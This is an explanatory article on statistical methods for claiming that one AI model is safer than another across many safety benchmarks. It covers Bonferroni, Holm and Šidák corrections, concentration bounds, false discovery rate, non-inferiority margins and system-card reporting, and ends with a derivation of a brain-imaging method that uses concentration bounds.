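# Concentration bounds and Bonferroni correction for claims that one AI model is safer than another across many benchmarks

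## Why do comparisons across many safety benchmarks produce false differences?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring an AI model's responses. One benchmark may test whether a language model refuses to help build a weapon, another whether it leaks private data. Because each covers only a small part of what people mean by safety, developers and outside evaluators run dozens of them and compare a new model with its predecessor or a rival on each one. The more comparisons they make, the more likely it is that at least one shows a difference due to chance alone. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

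The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, sets a stricter threshold for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. It has a reputation for missing real differences. Researchers in brain imaging, who may test thousands of locations in one study, have proposed an alternative based on concentration bounds, which are inequalities that limit how far a sample average is likely to stray from its true value. Judging whether such bounds could replace the Bonferroni correction for safety benchmarks requires knowing what the correction guarantees, under which conditions, and what its drawbacks are.

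### Chance differences in one suite

Here, a suite is a benchmark, and an item is a single prompt or task in it. Suppose models A and B answer the same items in 40 suites of 200 items each, and each response is scored 1 if safe and 0 if unsafe. The paired difference on an item is A's score minus B's, so it is +1 when only A responds safely, −1 when only B does, and 0 when the two agree. The average of the 200 paired differences in a suite is the gap between the two models' safety rates on that suite.

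Another 200 items of the same kind would have given a somewhat different gap between the two models' scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, and an evaluator wants to know the gap over that population. The measured gap also varies by chance because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on another try. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of variation over many pairs of models and found that the variation between repeated answers is usually larger in paired comparisons.

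The standard error measures the combined effect of the two. It is the typical distance between the observed gap and the true one, and for n independent items it equals s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. This example uses s = 0.3 for every suite. Wang found that on many benchmarks the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is the share of items that a model gets right. For models that respond safely to 90% of items, this gives a variance of about 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so s is about 0.3. Wang's main examples are coding and mathematics benchmarks, so 0.3 is only a plausible value for a safety suite. If the models are equally safe, s = 0.3 also means that they disagree on 9% of the items, or 18 out of 200.

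The standard error for each suite is then 0.3/√200 = 0.0212, or 2.1 percentage points. If each model had answered a separate set of 200 items, the variances of the two models would add up and the standard error would be 3.0 points. Pairing the models on the same items removes the noise that comes from some prompts being harder for both models.

Suppose A responds safely to 184 of the 200 items in a suite and B to 175. The gap is 4.5 points, or 2.12 standard errors. An analyst judges this gap by its p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two models were equally safe on the population of items. If averages of 200 items follow the normal distribution, the p-value here is about 0.034. Analysts usually call a difference significant when the p-value is at most 0.05, which happens when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 4.2 points in the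 running example.

This convention works only if the p-value is valid. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, defines a p-value as valid if, when the null hypothesis (here, that the models are equally safe) is true, the probability that the p-value is at or below any number c is no larger than c. With a cut-off of 0.05, a valid p-value therefore produces a false finding at most 5% of the time when the models are equally safe. A p-value above the cut-off supports no claim, including the claim that the models are equally safe.

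Even without a correction for many comparisons, this arithmetic can overturn a conclusion drawn from the raw scores. In an invented example of Miller's, one model leads by 3.1 and 2.7 points on two benchmarks and trails by 2.5 points on a third. Only the 2.5-point gap, which favors the model with fewer wins, is larger than chance could easily produce. This is because the third benchmark has many more items than the first, and its items do not come in related groups like those of the second.

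### Chance differences in forty suites

A 5% risk of a false finding is tolerable in a single comparison, but the risk accumulates across 40 suites. The analyst therefore needs to consider the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false finding in a family of comparisons. The family is the set of comparisons over which the analyst wants to limit that probability, here all 40.

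Let A and B be equally safe on every suite, and let the 40 tests be independent. Each test avoids a false finding with probability 0.95, so all of them avoid one with probability 0.95^40, which is about 0.13. The family-wise error rate is the remainder:

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87

If the true gap between the models is zero on all 40 suites, on average two suites will still show a "significant" difference, and the chance of two or more is about 60%. Counting only suites on which A appears safer still leaves a 64% chance of at least one false difference. The largest gap is the most likely to be reported in a headline, and in half of all such 40-suite comparisons it exceeds 5 points in one direction or the other.

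The 87% figure assumes that the tests are independent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. Six independent tests would have a family-wise error rate of 26.5%, but the simulated rate was 19.2%. The tests overlap because each model appears in three of them, so false findings tend to occur together and fewer simulated experiments contain any. The simulation compared several models on one benchmark, whereas the running example compares two models on many, but in both settings positive dependence between tests usually lowers the error rate, which can still be several times 5%.

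The size of the correction depends on how many comparisons were made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a demonstration that ranks nine models. It highlights only the eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking but corrects for all 36 possible pairs, on the ground that unreported comparisons still count. After the correction, the models in three of the eight neighbouring pairs are statistically indistinguishable. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who runs 40 suites and publishes the five with the largest gaps should correct for all 40.

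### The Bonferroni correction

The Bonferroni correction follows from the union bound (also known as Boole's inequality). The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If the events can happen together, the sum is too high because it counts the overlap more than once.

Let m be the number of comparisons, α the family-wise error rate that the analyst will accept, and m₀ the unknown number of suites on which the models really are equally safe. The Bonferroni correction declares a difference significant only if its p-value is at most α/m. On each of the m₀ suites a valid p-value falls that low with probability at most α/m. Summing over them gives

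P(at least one false finding) ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α

Roquain (2010), in *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses*, derives the same result from the expected number of false findings. The probability of at least one false finding cannot exceed that expected number, which is at most α.

The derivation makes no assumption about how the tests depend on one another. The guarantee therefore holds even if the suites share items or the models' errors are correlated across suites, provided that the p-value for each suite is valid on its own. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024), an online set of notes, describes Bonferroni as assuming that false positives on different tests never coincide, but the correction does not need that assumption. The union bound is exact if false positives never coincide, and otherwise the true error rate is lower than the bound.

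For the 40 suites, α/m is 0.05/40 = 0.00125. A two-sided p-value that small requires a gap of 3.23 standard errors, so the smallest significant difference rises from 4.2 points to 6.8 points. The earlier suite's 4.5-point gap, with a p-value of 0.034, is now far from significant.

Bonferroni correction reduces power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists. If A is 6 points safer on some suite, the uncorrected test detects this about 81% of the time and the corrected test roughly a third of the time. To bring the corrected threshold back down to 4.2 points, each suite would need about 540 items instead of 200. In a real comparison, Mandujano Reyes tested all 15 pairs among six language models on 1,497 questions from a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark. Five pairs differed significantly before correction and three after.

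A statistical procedure is conservative if its true error rate is below the stated level, and liberal if it is above. Bonferroni is only slightly conservative when the tests are independent. With 40 independent tests and no real differences, the family-wise error rate is 4.9% against a stated 5%. Bonferroni becomes very conservative when the tests largely repeat one another, and this is when complaints that it is too strict are most justified. In the extreme case that Roquain considers, all the p-values are equal, so the threshold could be α itself. Forty copies of one suite, each tested at 0.00125, would have a family-wise error rate of 0.125%, one fortieth of the 5% the analyst was willing to accept.

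### Holm and Šidák

The last step of the derivation also loosens the bound by replacing m₀ with the larger number m. If the models truly differ on 10 suites, only the other 30 can produce a false finding, and the bound is 30 × 0.00125 = 3.75%. The analyst does not know m₀, but the data carry some information about it. *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) shows how to use that information while keeping the chance of any false finding at or below 5%.

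Holm's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with α/40, the second with α/39, the third with α/38, and so on, stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold, and declares every difference before that point significant. Suppose m₀ of the m suites have no true difference. If the procedure wrongly declares a difference on one of them, all its findings before the first such error were correct, so there were at most m − m₀ of them, and the threshold for the error is at most α/m₀. A false finding therefore requires at least one of m₀ valid p-values to be at or below α/m₀, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most α. As with Bonferroni, the argument makes no assumption about dependence.

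Holm's procedure detects every difference that Bonferroni detects and sometimes more, which is why Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call it uniformly better. The gain depends on how many clear differences there are. In the running example, the threshold for the first suite is the same 6.8 points as with Bonferroni. It drops to 6.7 points after ten significant suites and to 6.4 after twenty. The last suite is tested at the uncorrected 4.2 points only if the other 39 are significant. The gain was also modest in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), which reports 2,496 tests in 16 families of 156. Of these, 1,798 were significant without correction, 1,347 with Bonferroni and 1,400 with Holm. Holm therefore recovered 53 of the 451 findings that Bonferroni had removed, without requiring any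 extra assumption.

The Šidák correction tries to improve on the union bound itself. If the tests are independent, the family-wise error rate with a per-test level q is exactly 1 − (1 − q)^m, and setting this equal to α gives

q = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m)

For 40 tests, q is 0.00128, compared with Bonferroni's 0.00125. This lowers the smallest significant difference from 6.85 to 6.83 points, a change of 0.02 points, which is much less than the half point that a single item contributes in a suite of 200. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* explains that the gain is small because two independent false findings seldom coincide when false findings are rare, so assuming independence is almost the same as assuming they never coincide. It concludes that a correction much more lenient than Bonferroni needs positive association between the tests.

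Šidák's correction is valid for independent tests, and also for some correlated ones. Šidák (1967), in *Rectangular Confidence Regions for the Means of Multivariate Normal Distributions*, proved that if several averages are jointly normal, with any pattern of correlation, the probability that all of them stay within given distances of their true values, on either side, is at least as high as it would be under independence. The proof covers variances that are known, or unknown but equal; for unknown and unequal variances, Šidák referred readers to the Bonferroni inequality. *Asymptotic control of FWER under Gaussian assumption* (2020) uses the same inequality as the 1967 proof for tests whose statistics become normal as the sample grows. Two-sided tests on suites with many items approximately fit that description. Outside these conditions, the correction can let the family-wise error rate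 exceed 5%, but only slightly. By the union bound, the rate for 40 tests at Šidák's level is at most 5.13%.

| Procedure | Level for each suite | Smallest significant difference | Condition on dependence between suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 4.2 points | No family-wise guarantee |
| Šidák | 0.00128 | 6.8 points | Independence, or two-sided tests on jointly normal averages |
| Bonferroni | 0.00125 | 6.8 points | None |
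| Holm | From 0.00125 up to 0.05 | From 6.8 down to 4.2 points | None |

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Šidák correction for confidence intervals that must hold simultaneously in samples of fewer than 100. For the 40 suites, Šidák and Bonferroni give practically the same result, and Bonferroni requires weaker assumptions.

### Hoeffding's inequality

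All four rows of the table depend on accurate p-values, but the p-values in the running example come from a normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation suits benchmarks with thousands of items but understates the uncertainty on small ones. Their concern applies to suites of 200 items. Correcting for many comparisons makes the problem worse because it relies on the far tails of the distribution, where the approximation is least accurate.

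In the running example, each suite has 200 items, so a gap above 6.8 points means a net lead of at least 14 items. If the models are equally safe and disagree on 9% of items, the true probability that either one leads by that much is about 0.16%, but the normal approximation puts it at the 0.125% cut-off. Over 40 independent suites, the family-wise error rate is therefore about 6% instead of 5%. The excess is small, but the Bonferroni guarantee fails because the approximation makes the p-values too small.

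A concentration bound avoids the approximation. The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent and let each lie between fixed limits a and b. Then for any t > 0 the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by t or more satisfies

P(average − expected value ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt² / (b − a)²)

The same bound applies when the sample mean is below the true mean by at least t, so the bound for a deviation in either direction is twice as large. Paired differences lie between −1 and +1, so b − a = 2 and the two-sided bound is 2·exp(−nt²/2). The inequality holds for every n and doesn't require a normal distribution or an estimate of the standard deviation.

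Hoeffding's inequality requires bounded scores and independent items. Its proof starts from the expected value of an exponential function of the sum of the scores. Because the items are independent, this expected value splits into a product with one factor per item, and the score limits a and b bound each factor. If some items are near-copies of others, so that a model's result on one largely predicts its result on another, the expected value no longer splits this way and the bound as stated fails. Bonferroni works even when suites are dependent, but a Hoeffding p-value still requires independent items within its suite.

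*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) uses Hoeffding's inequality to compute a valid p-value for each hypothesis, then applies the Bonferroni correction to those p-values. The correction is needed because the concentration bound covers only the uncertainty in one average, not the number of averages tested. A concentration bound on a single suite therefore cannot replace a correction for 40 suites, unless the method accounts for the other 39 in some other way.

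Hoeffding's inequality is conservative for a different reason. It uses the limits on the paired differences but not their actual spread, so it has to hold even in the worst case, where the models disagree on every item and the differences have a standard deviation of 1. In the running example the standard deviation is 0.3, so the true probability of a large gap is far smaller than the bound, and a test based on the bound requires a larger gap than one based on the normal approximation.

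## Which claims that a model is safer need family-wise control?

With 40 suites, "A is safer than B" could mean that A is safer on specific suites the analyst names, on at least one suite, on average, on every suite, or on some minimum number of suites. These claims are false under different conditions, so each needs its own test. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false finding among the 40 suites, which only some of these claims require.

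All of the claims are directional, so the examples here count a result in A's favor only if A scores higher. They keep the two-sided p-values and thresholds of the running example, in which each suite has 200 items and a standard error of 2.1 points, but set a suite's p-value to 1 if B scores higher. This is slightly stricter than necessary, since a one-sided test at the 5% level would require a lead of 3.5 points instead of 4.2.

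### Named suites, any suite and the average

A report that model A is safer on the privacy and weapons suites needs family-wise control. Readers may act on either finding, so one false finding does harm even if the rest are right. The analyst should apply Holm's procedure, or Bonferroni, to all 40 suites and name only those that pass.

The claim that A is safer on at least one suite, with no suite named, is weaker. Its null hypothesis, called the global null, is that A is safer on none of the 40 suites. Bonferroni rejects it when the smallest p-value is at most 0.00125, which requires a lead of 6.8 points on some suite. Fisher's method pools the evidence from all the suites. It multiplies the sum of the p-values' logarithms by −2 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 80 degrees of freedom, two for each suite. If A led by 2.7 points on every suite, each p-value would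 be about 0.20 and Bonferroni would not reject the global null, but Fisher's combined p-value would be about 0.0005.

Fisher's method, however, requires independent suites. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, simulated 100 comparisons with no true difference, of which 34 were independent and the rest fell into two groups of positively correlated comparisons. Fisher's method gave a false positive in 23.4% of the runs and Bonferroni in 4.6%. Even with independent suites, the global claim is of little use in a safety report, because it can be true of a model that is safer on one suite and less safe on the other 39.

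The claim that A is safer on average involves one hypothesis and one test, so it needs no correction. If the suites are independent, the standard error of the average gap is 2.1/√40, or 0.34 points, and a lead of 0.7 points is significant. However, A can be safer on average and still be less safe on some suites. If A were 1 point safer on 39 suites and 6 points less safe on the last, the true average gap would still be 0.8 points in A's favor.

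The average also depends on how the analyst weights the suites. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) ranked 24 language models by their mean score on five safety benchmarks, ranging in size from 100 prompts to 58,492 questions. The five benchmarks count equally, so one prompt in the smallest has as much influence on the ranking as 585 questions in the largest. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying each failure rate by how common such requests are in real use. In the conversations it drew on, requests for sexual content were about 120 times as common as requests about self-harm, so an average weighted this way would depend heavily on failures involving sexual content and hardly at all on those involving self-harm. An analyst who tries several sets of weights and reports the most favorable one is again making several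 comparisons, so the analyst has to fix the weights before the results are in.

### Safer on every suite

The claim that A is safer on every suite is the strongest of the five, yet it needs no correction. Suppose the claim is false because A is no safer than B on suite 17. The analyst makes the claim only if all 40 tests are significant, including the one on suite 17. A valid test at the 0.05 level gives a significant result there at most 5% of the time, so the chance of wrongly making the claim is also at most 5%, even though each suite is tested at the full 0.05 level. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The analyst makes the claim if the largest of the 40 p-values is at most 0.05.

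When an analyst names the individual suites on which a model is safer, a single false positive is an error. In an intersection-union test, a false positive leads to a false claim only if the other 39 tests are also significant. Like Bonferroni's, this argument holds for any dependence among the suites.

Requiring every test to succeed is also why the combined test has so little power. Suppose A is 6 points safer on all 40 suites. Each test detects this with probability 0.81, and if the suites are independent, the chance that all 40 detect it is about 1 in 5,000. To raise that chance to 80%, A would have to be about 9.5 points safer on every suite. If B responds safely to 90% of the items on each suite, A would have to respond safely to more than 99% of them.

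### Safer on at least 30 of 40 suites

A claim about a minimum number of suites lies between "at least one" and "every". Dror and colleagues recommend the partial conjunction test for it, which Benjamini and Heller developed in 2008. Let m be the number of suites, u the number on which A is supposed to be safer, and p₍ᵤ₎ the u-th smallest p-value. The Bonferroni form of the test accepts the claim if

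(m − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎ ≤ α

To claim that a model is safer on at least 30 of 40 suites, the 30th smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/11, or 0.0045, because m − u + 1 = 40 − 30 + 1 = 11. That corresponds to a lead of 6.0 points on 30 suites.

The test divides 0.05 by 11 because, if the claim is false, A is safer on at most 29 of the 40 suites, which leaves at least 11 on which it is not. If at least 30 of the 40 p-values are at or below 0.05/11, or about 0.0045, at most 10 are above it, so any given 11 of the suites on which A is not safer must include at least one p-value at or below it. By the union bound, the probability of that is at most 11 × 0.05/11, or 5%. Setting u to 1 gives the Bonferroni test of the global null, and setting it to 40 gives the intersection-union test.

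| Claim | Condition at the 5% level | Lead that A needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safer on a named suite | Its p-value is at most 0.00125 (Bonferroni) | 6.8 points on that suite |
| Safer on at least one suite | Smallest p-value is at most 0.00125 (Bonferroni) | 6.8 points on any one suite |
| Safer on average | One test of the average gap | 0.7 points on average |
| Safer on at least 30 suites | 30th smallest p-value is at most 0.0045 | 6.0 points on 30 suites |
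| Safer on every suite | Largest p-value is at most 0.05 | 4.2 points on all 40 suites |

Allowing ten failures greatly increases power. If A is truly 8 points safer on all 40 suites and the suites are independent, a test that A is safer on at least 30 suites succeeds about 92% of the time, compared with about 24% for a test that A is safer on all 40.

The partial conjunction test can also support a claim about the number of suites when Holm's procedure can't identify any of them. If A leads by 6.1 points on 30 suites and is level with B on the other ten, the 30 p-values are each about 0.004. None reaches Holm's first threshold of 0.00125, but the partial conjunction p-value is about 11 × 0.004 = 0.044, which is below 0.05 and supports the claim that A is safer on at least 30 suites. This works only if the analyst chose the number 30 in advance. To estimate the number from the data, Dror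 and colleagues test u = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first failure. In the Bonferroni form, these are the steps of Holm's procedure, so the analyst gets the same number from Holm's procedure and can also name the suites.

Dror and colleagues applied this counting method to published comparisons of language systems on four tasks. For sentiment classification, 10 of 12 differences were significant at the 0.05 level without correction, and the Bonferroni form supported 6. At the 0.01 level, the counts were 6 and 2. For word similarity, also with 12 datasets, the count fell from 8 to 6. The correction changed nothing where the differences were large, as when one grammar parser beat another on all seven kinds of text by every method.

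Their fourth task shows why the direction of a difference matters. They compared two systems that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, MIMICK and CHAR→TAG, in 23 languages. The difference was significant in eleven languages without correction and in six with it. MIMICK was more accurate in three of those six and less accurate in the other three. The data therefore support a difference between the systems in six languages, but not a claim that MIMICK is better in all six. A safety report that counted significant differences without checking their direction could present regressions as improvements.

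### False discovery rate

Some analysts can accept a few false findings if most of their findings are right. The false discovery proportion is the share of findings that are false, or zero if there are no findings, and the false discovery rate is its expected value. The usual way to control this rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which the *evalci* library offers alongside Holm's. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of the m p-values is at most k × α/m, and declares the k smallest significant. The procedure is valid for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence.

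With 40 suites and ten findings, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure requires the tenth-smallest p-value to be at most 0.0125, which corresponds to a lead of at least 5.3 points. Holm's procedure requires 6.7 points at the same step. If the models are equally safe on every suite, every finding is false, so any finding makes the false discovery proportion 1 and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate.

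*Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* (Lehmann and Romano, 2005) explains that looser targets are appealing because, with tens or hundreds of thousands of tests, family-wise control is so strict that it has little chance of detecting individual differences. The paper also describes a looser target that is closer to family-wise control, the probability of k or more false findings. Testing each comparison at kα/m keeps this probability at or below α, however the tests depend on one another, because the expected number of false findings is then at most kα. An analyst with 40 suites who could tolerate one false finding, but not two, would test each suite at 0.0025 and need a lead of 6.4 points instead of 6.8, which is a small gain.

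A safety team might prefer to control the false discovery rate when it is screening, for example to decide which of 40 suites to run again with new items. A false alarm then wastes some computing time, and the second run will probably expose it. Controlling the false discovery rate is less suitable for a published list of named improvements, because it limits the average share of false findings over many reports and gives no assurance about the one finding that a reader picks out.

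An evaluator can also loosen the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold by adding easy suites. Suppose an evaluator adds 20 suites on which A is certain to win clearly to a comparison that already covers 20. The threshold for a single finding among the original 20 then rises from 0.0025 to 0.026. Under Holm's procedure it stays at 0.0025, because that procedure divides 0.05 by the number of suites left to test, which is 20 again after the clear wins are counted.

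### Missed regressions and non-inferiority margins

A strict correction misses more real differences, so it is cautious when a developer claims that a new model is safer, but not when the claim is that the new model has not become less safe. Suppose A is meant to replace B and is truly 6 points less safe on one suite. The Bonferroni correction for 40 suites cuts the chance of detecting this drop from 81% to about a third, as it does for a 6-point gain, and a correction for 200 suites would cut it to about a fifth. A developer who reports only the regressions that survive correction can therefore expect to report fewer of them by running more suites.

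A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new model. The evaluator sets a margin, the largest acceptable loss of safety on a suite. The null hypothesis is that A is less safe than B by at least that margin, and the evaluator rejects it only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies above the negative of the margin. Suppose A trails B by 2 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +2.2 points. The regression is not significant, but A fails a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin because the interval includes losses of up to 6.2 points. With an interval of the same width, A would pass only if it trailed by less than 0.8 points.

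A claim that one model is "no worse" than another needs a margin, because when two models are equally safe, no finite number of items can rule out a tiny loss. The margin should reflect the harm at stake, and it could reasonably be smaller for help with weapons than for mild rudeness. Existing benchmarks offer little guidance on how to set it. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels in a principled way.

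"No worse on any suite" is a claim about every suite, so the intersection-union argument applies and each non-inferiority test can use the full significance level. If the models are equally safe and the margin is 5 points, the new model passes the test on each 200-item suite about 65% of the time, and its chance of passing on all 40 is negligible. An 80% chance of passing on all 40 would require about 730 items per suite, or about 4,550 with a margin of 2 points. Having too few items makes it harder for the new model to pass these tests, whereas in a search for significant regressions it helps the new model by making regressions harder to detect.

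A developer may want to claim that A is no worse on any of the 40 suites and safer on at least one. Both parts have to be true, so the analyst can again test each part at the full 5%. Only the second part needs a correction, because an improvement on any one of the 40 suites would satisfy it.

### Reporting practice in late 2026

Developers publish their safety comparisons mainly in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has five tables of results on challenging prompts, users under 18, agents, image inputs and fixed jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). OpenAI also reports results on multi-turn jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitorability. The family of comparisons is therefore large and extends well beyond any one table. OpenAI mentions no correction for multiple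 comparisons in the text accompanying the five tables.

OpenAI says that Astra performed "on par with or better than" its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all safety evaluations. The claim that Astra is no worse on any suite needs no family-wise correction, but it does need a margin that defines how much worse still counts as "on par", and OpenAI doesn't give one. For image inputs, OpenAI writes that the regression on hate "is not statistically significant". Without the size of the confidence interval, a reader cannot tell whether the data rule out a serious regression or the test was too small to detect one.

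The results for users under 18 are stronger evidence. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. If the two models were equally safe and the categories independent, Astra would score higher in all six by chance less than 2% of the time. This is decent evidence that Astra is safer in at least one category. To show that it is safer in each of the six, OpenAI would need a significant difference in every one.

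OpenAI gives a 95% confidence interval for each model's refusal rate on fixed jailbreaks. This is more informative than a bare percentage, but it is not an interval for the difference between models. In the running example, each model's interval would extend 4.2 points either way, so the two intervals would overlap until the gap reached 8.3 points. A paired test on the same items is significant at a gap of 4.2 points.

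Even a gain that looks decisive may not be significant after correction if the benchmark has too few items. OpenAI reports that robustness to indirect prompt injection, in which third-party content carries malicious instructions to an agent, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If the test used 200 independent attacks, failures would have fallen from seven or eight to one or none. The p-value would be about 0.01, which is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for 40 suites. With 2,000 attacks, the same gain would easily remain significant.

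Some of these comparisons also favor the new model by design. OpenAI built its challenging prompts around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and it says the fixed jailbreaks were designed to defeat earlier models. A new model can beat its predecessor on such items without being safer on a fresh sample of requests. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not remove this bias, because the p-values are already biased before the correction is applied.

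Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, lists regressions alongside gains. In multi-turn conversations, the model improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic says the model performed similarly to or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation, and describes its election integrity results as slightly lower but "within the margin of error". Both statements raise the same problem as OpenAI's, since a result within the margin of error is compatible with both no change and a loss as large as that margin. Anthropic called the results for another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, mixed, and noted that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Reporting the results as mixed avoids letting an average hide the regressions.

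The benchmarks seldom report the information a correction needs. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 and found that 79% rely mainly or only on the proportion of responses that pass or fail, typically without a confidence interval. Although 94% acknowledge uncertainty in some form, most do so in a disclaimer. A few report 95% intervals or worst-case bounds from concentration inequalities. Because Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand, they treat these counts as indicative. A reader who has only two pass rates and the number of items has to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of items, which raises the Bonferroni threshold in the running example from 6.8 to 9.7 points.

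## How does the bound-based method from brain imaging work?

Brain-imaging studies face the same problem as a comparison over 40 suites, but with far more tests. A brain scan consists of small cubes called voxels, and a study of Alzheimer's disease may test at each voxel whether patients and healthy controls differ in their amount of grey matter. The scans in Jiménez-Mesa, Suckling and colleagues (2021), *Deep Learning in current Neuroimaging*, contain about 2.1 million voxels (121 × 145 × 121). The standard software, Statistical Parametric Mapping (SPM), runs a t-test at every voxel and can raise the threshold to keep the family-wise error rate at 5%. It usually calculates that threshold with random field theory, which accounts for the similarity of neighbouring voxels and is less strict than Bonferroni when the map is smooth.

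In *Statistical Agnostic Mapping*, Gorriz (2019) found maps corrected in this way very conservative and proposed a less conservative procedure based on concentration inequalities. Gorriz, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2021) published the journal version under the same title. Statistical Agnostic Mapping (SAM) tests whole brain regions, measuring how well a classifier can tell patients from controls using each region alone. It is "agnostic" because it assumes no particular distribution for the data. Each region corresponds to a suite in the running example.

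The comparisons with SPM support the complaint about strictness mainly in small samples. In a hearing experiment on one person, SPM found no significant area in 20 scans. But with all 417 people in an Alzheimer's dataset, it marked voxels in more than 80 of 116 regions, even after family-wise correction. Gorriz and colleagues regard this as a fault too, because in large samples SPM can find highly significant differences that are too small to matter. SAM marked the same regions with 200 people as with 417.

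### From a brain scan to a corrected accuracy

The main example compares 188 people with Alzheimer's disease and 229 healthy controls. The analyst first divides each brain into 116 regions with a standard anatomical atlas. A region contains hundreds to thousands of voxels, which the analyst reduces to one number per person by partial least squares. Let X be a table with one row per person and one column per voxel, and Y the column of diagnoses. Partial least squares finds the voxel weights ω, scaled so that their squares sum to 1, that maximize

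cov(Xω, Y)²

The weighted sum Xω is the region's single feature. Voxels where patients and controls differ most get the largest weights.

The analyst then fits a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary. With only one feature, the boundary is a cut-off, and the classifier labels everyone on one side a patient. In SAM, the analyst fits the classifier to all 417 people and measures its accuracy on the same people. Cross-validation, the more common approach, tests a classifier on people left out of the fitting. Gorriz and colleagues avoid it here because dividing an already small sample gives unstable results.

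A classifier's accuracy on the data it was fitted to is too high, because it can pick up accidental patterns. Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues measured this by shuffling the labels of 246 people, half of whom carried a mutation that causes Alzheimer's disease. With nothing left to learn, accuracy averaged 49.6% on held-out people but 56.4% on the fitted data.

SAM therefore subtracts a complexity penalty Δ:

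corrected accuracy = fitted accuracy − Δ

The penalty should be large enough that the true accuracy is at least as high as the corrected one with probability 1 − δ, where δ is usually 0.05. Finally, the analyst tests the corrected accuracy against 50%, the accuracy of guessing. In the Alzheimer's data, accuracy peaked in the hippocampus, the amygdala and parts of the temporal lobe, regions the disease is known to affect.

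### Deriving the penalty

Let P(g) be the true error rate of a classifier g in the population, and Pₙ(g) its error rate on the n people in the study. Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the two for a classifier chosen in advance. It doesn't cover a classifier that the analyst chose because it made few errors on these very people. The derivation therefore looks at the largest gap over the whole class G of classifiers that the analyst could have chosen:

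Δₙ = max over g in G of |Pₙ(g) − P(g)|

Whichever classifier the fitting selects, its true error rate is at most Pₙ(g) + Δₙ, so we need to bound Δₙ, the largest gap. The lecture notes *Chapter 7 Rademacher complexity* outline the usual method, which is to show that Δₙ stays close to its mean and then bound the mean.

McDiarmid's inequality deals with the first part. Suppose that f is a function of n independent observations, and that replacing any one observation changes f by at most c. Then for any t > 0

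P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / (nc²))

Replacing one person changes each classifier's error rate by at most 1/n, so it changes Δₙ by at most 1/n as well. With c = 1/n the bound becomes exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δₙ ≤ E[Δₙ] + √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

For 417 people and δ = 0.05, the second term is 6.0 points. If f is a plain average, McDiarmid's inequality reduces to Hoeffding's. McDiarmid's inequality also requires independent observations, as Hoeffding's does, although *On the Subgaussianity of Quantized Linear Maps* (2026) credits Valentin Roth with work on versions of it for dependent observations.

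The mean E[Δₙ] still involves the unknown true error rates. An argument called symmetrisation removes them by imagining a second sample of n people. A classifier's true error rate is its expected error rate in this second sample, so the largest gap between sample and truth is, on average, no bigger than the largest gap between two samples. Both samples come from the same population, so exchanging a person in one for a person in the other leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a coin toss can decide each exchange. This leads to

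E[Δₙ] ≤ 2 × E[max over g in G of |(1/n) Σ σᵢg(Zᵢ)|]

Here g(Zᵢ) is 1 if the classifier is wrong about person i and 0 if it is right, and σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expectation on the right is the Rademacher complexity of the class. It is large if, for most sequences of random signs, some classifier in the class makes errors that correlate with the signs. The standard argument makes the comparison with a second sample. Gorriz and colleagues describe it as a comparison with a randomly chosen second classifier, but they reach the same Rademacher term.

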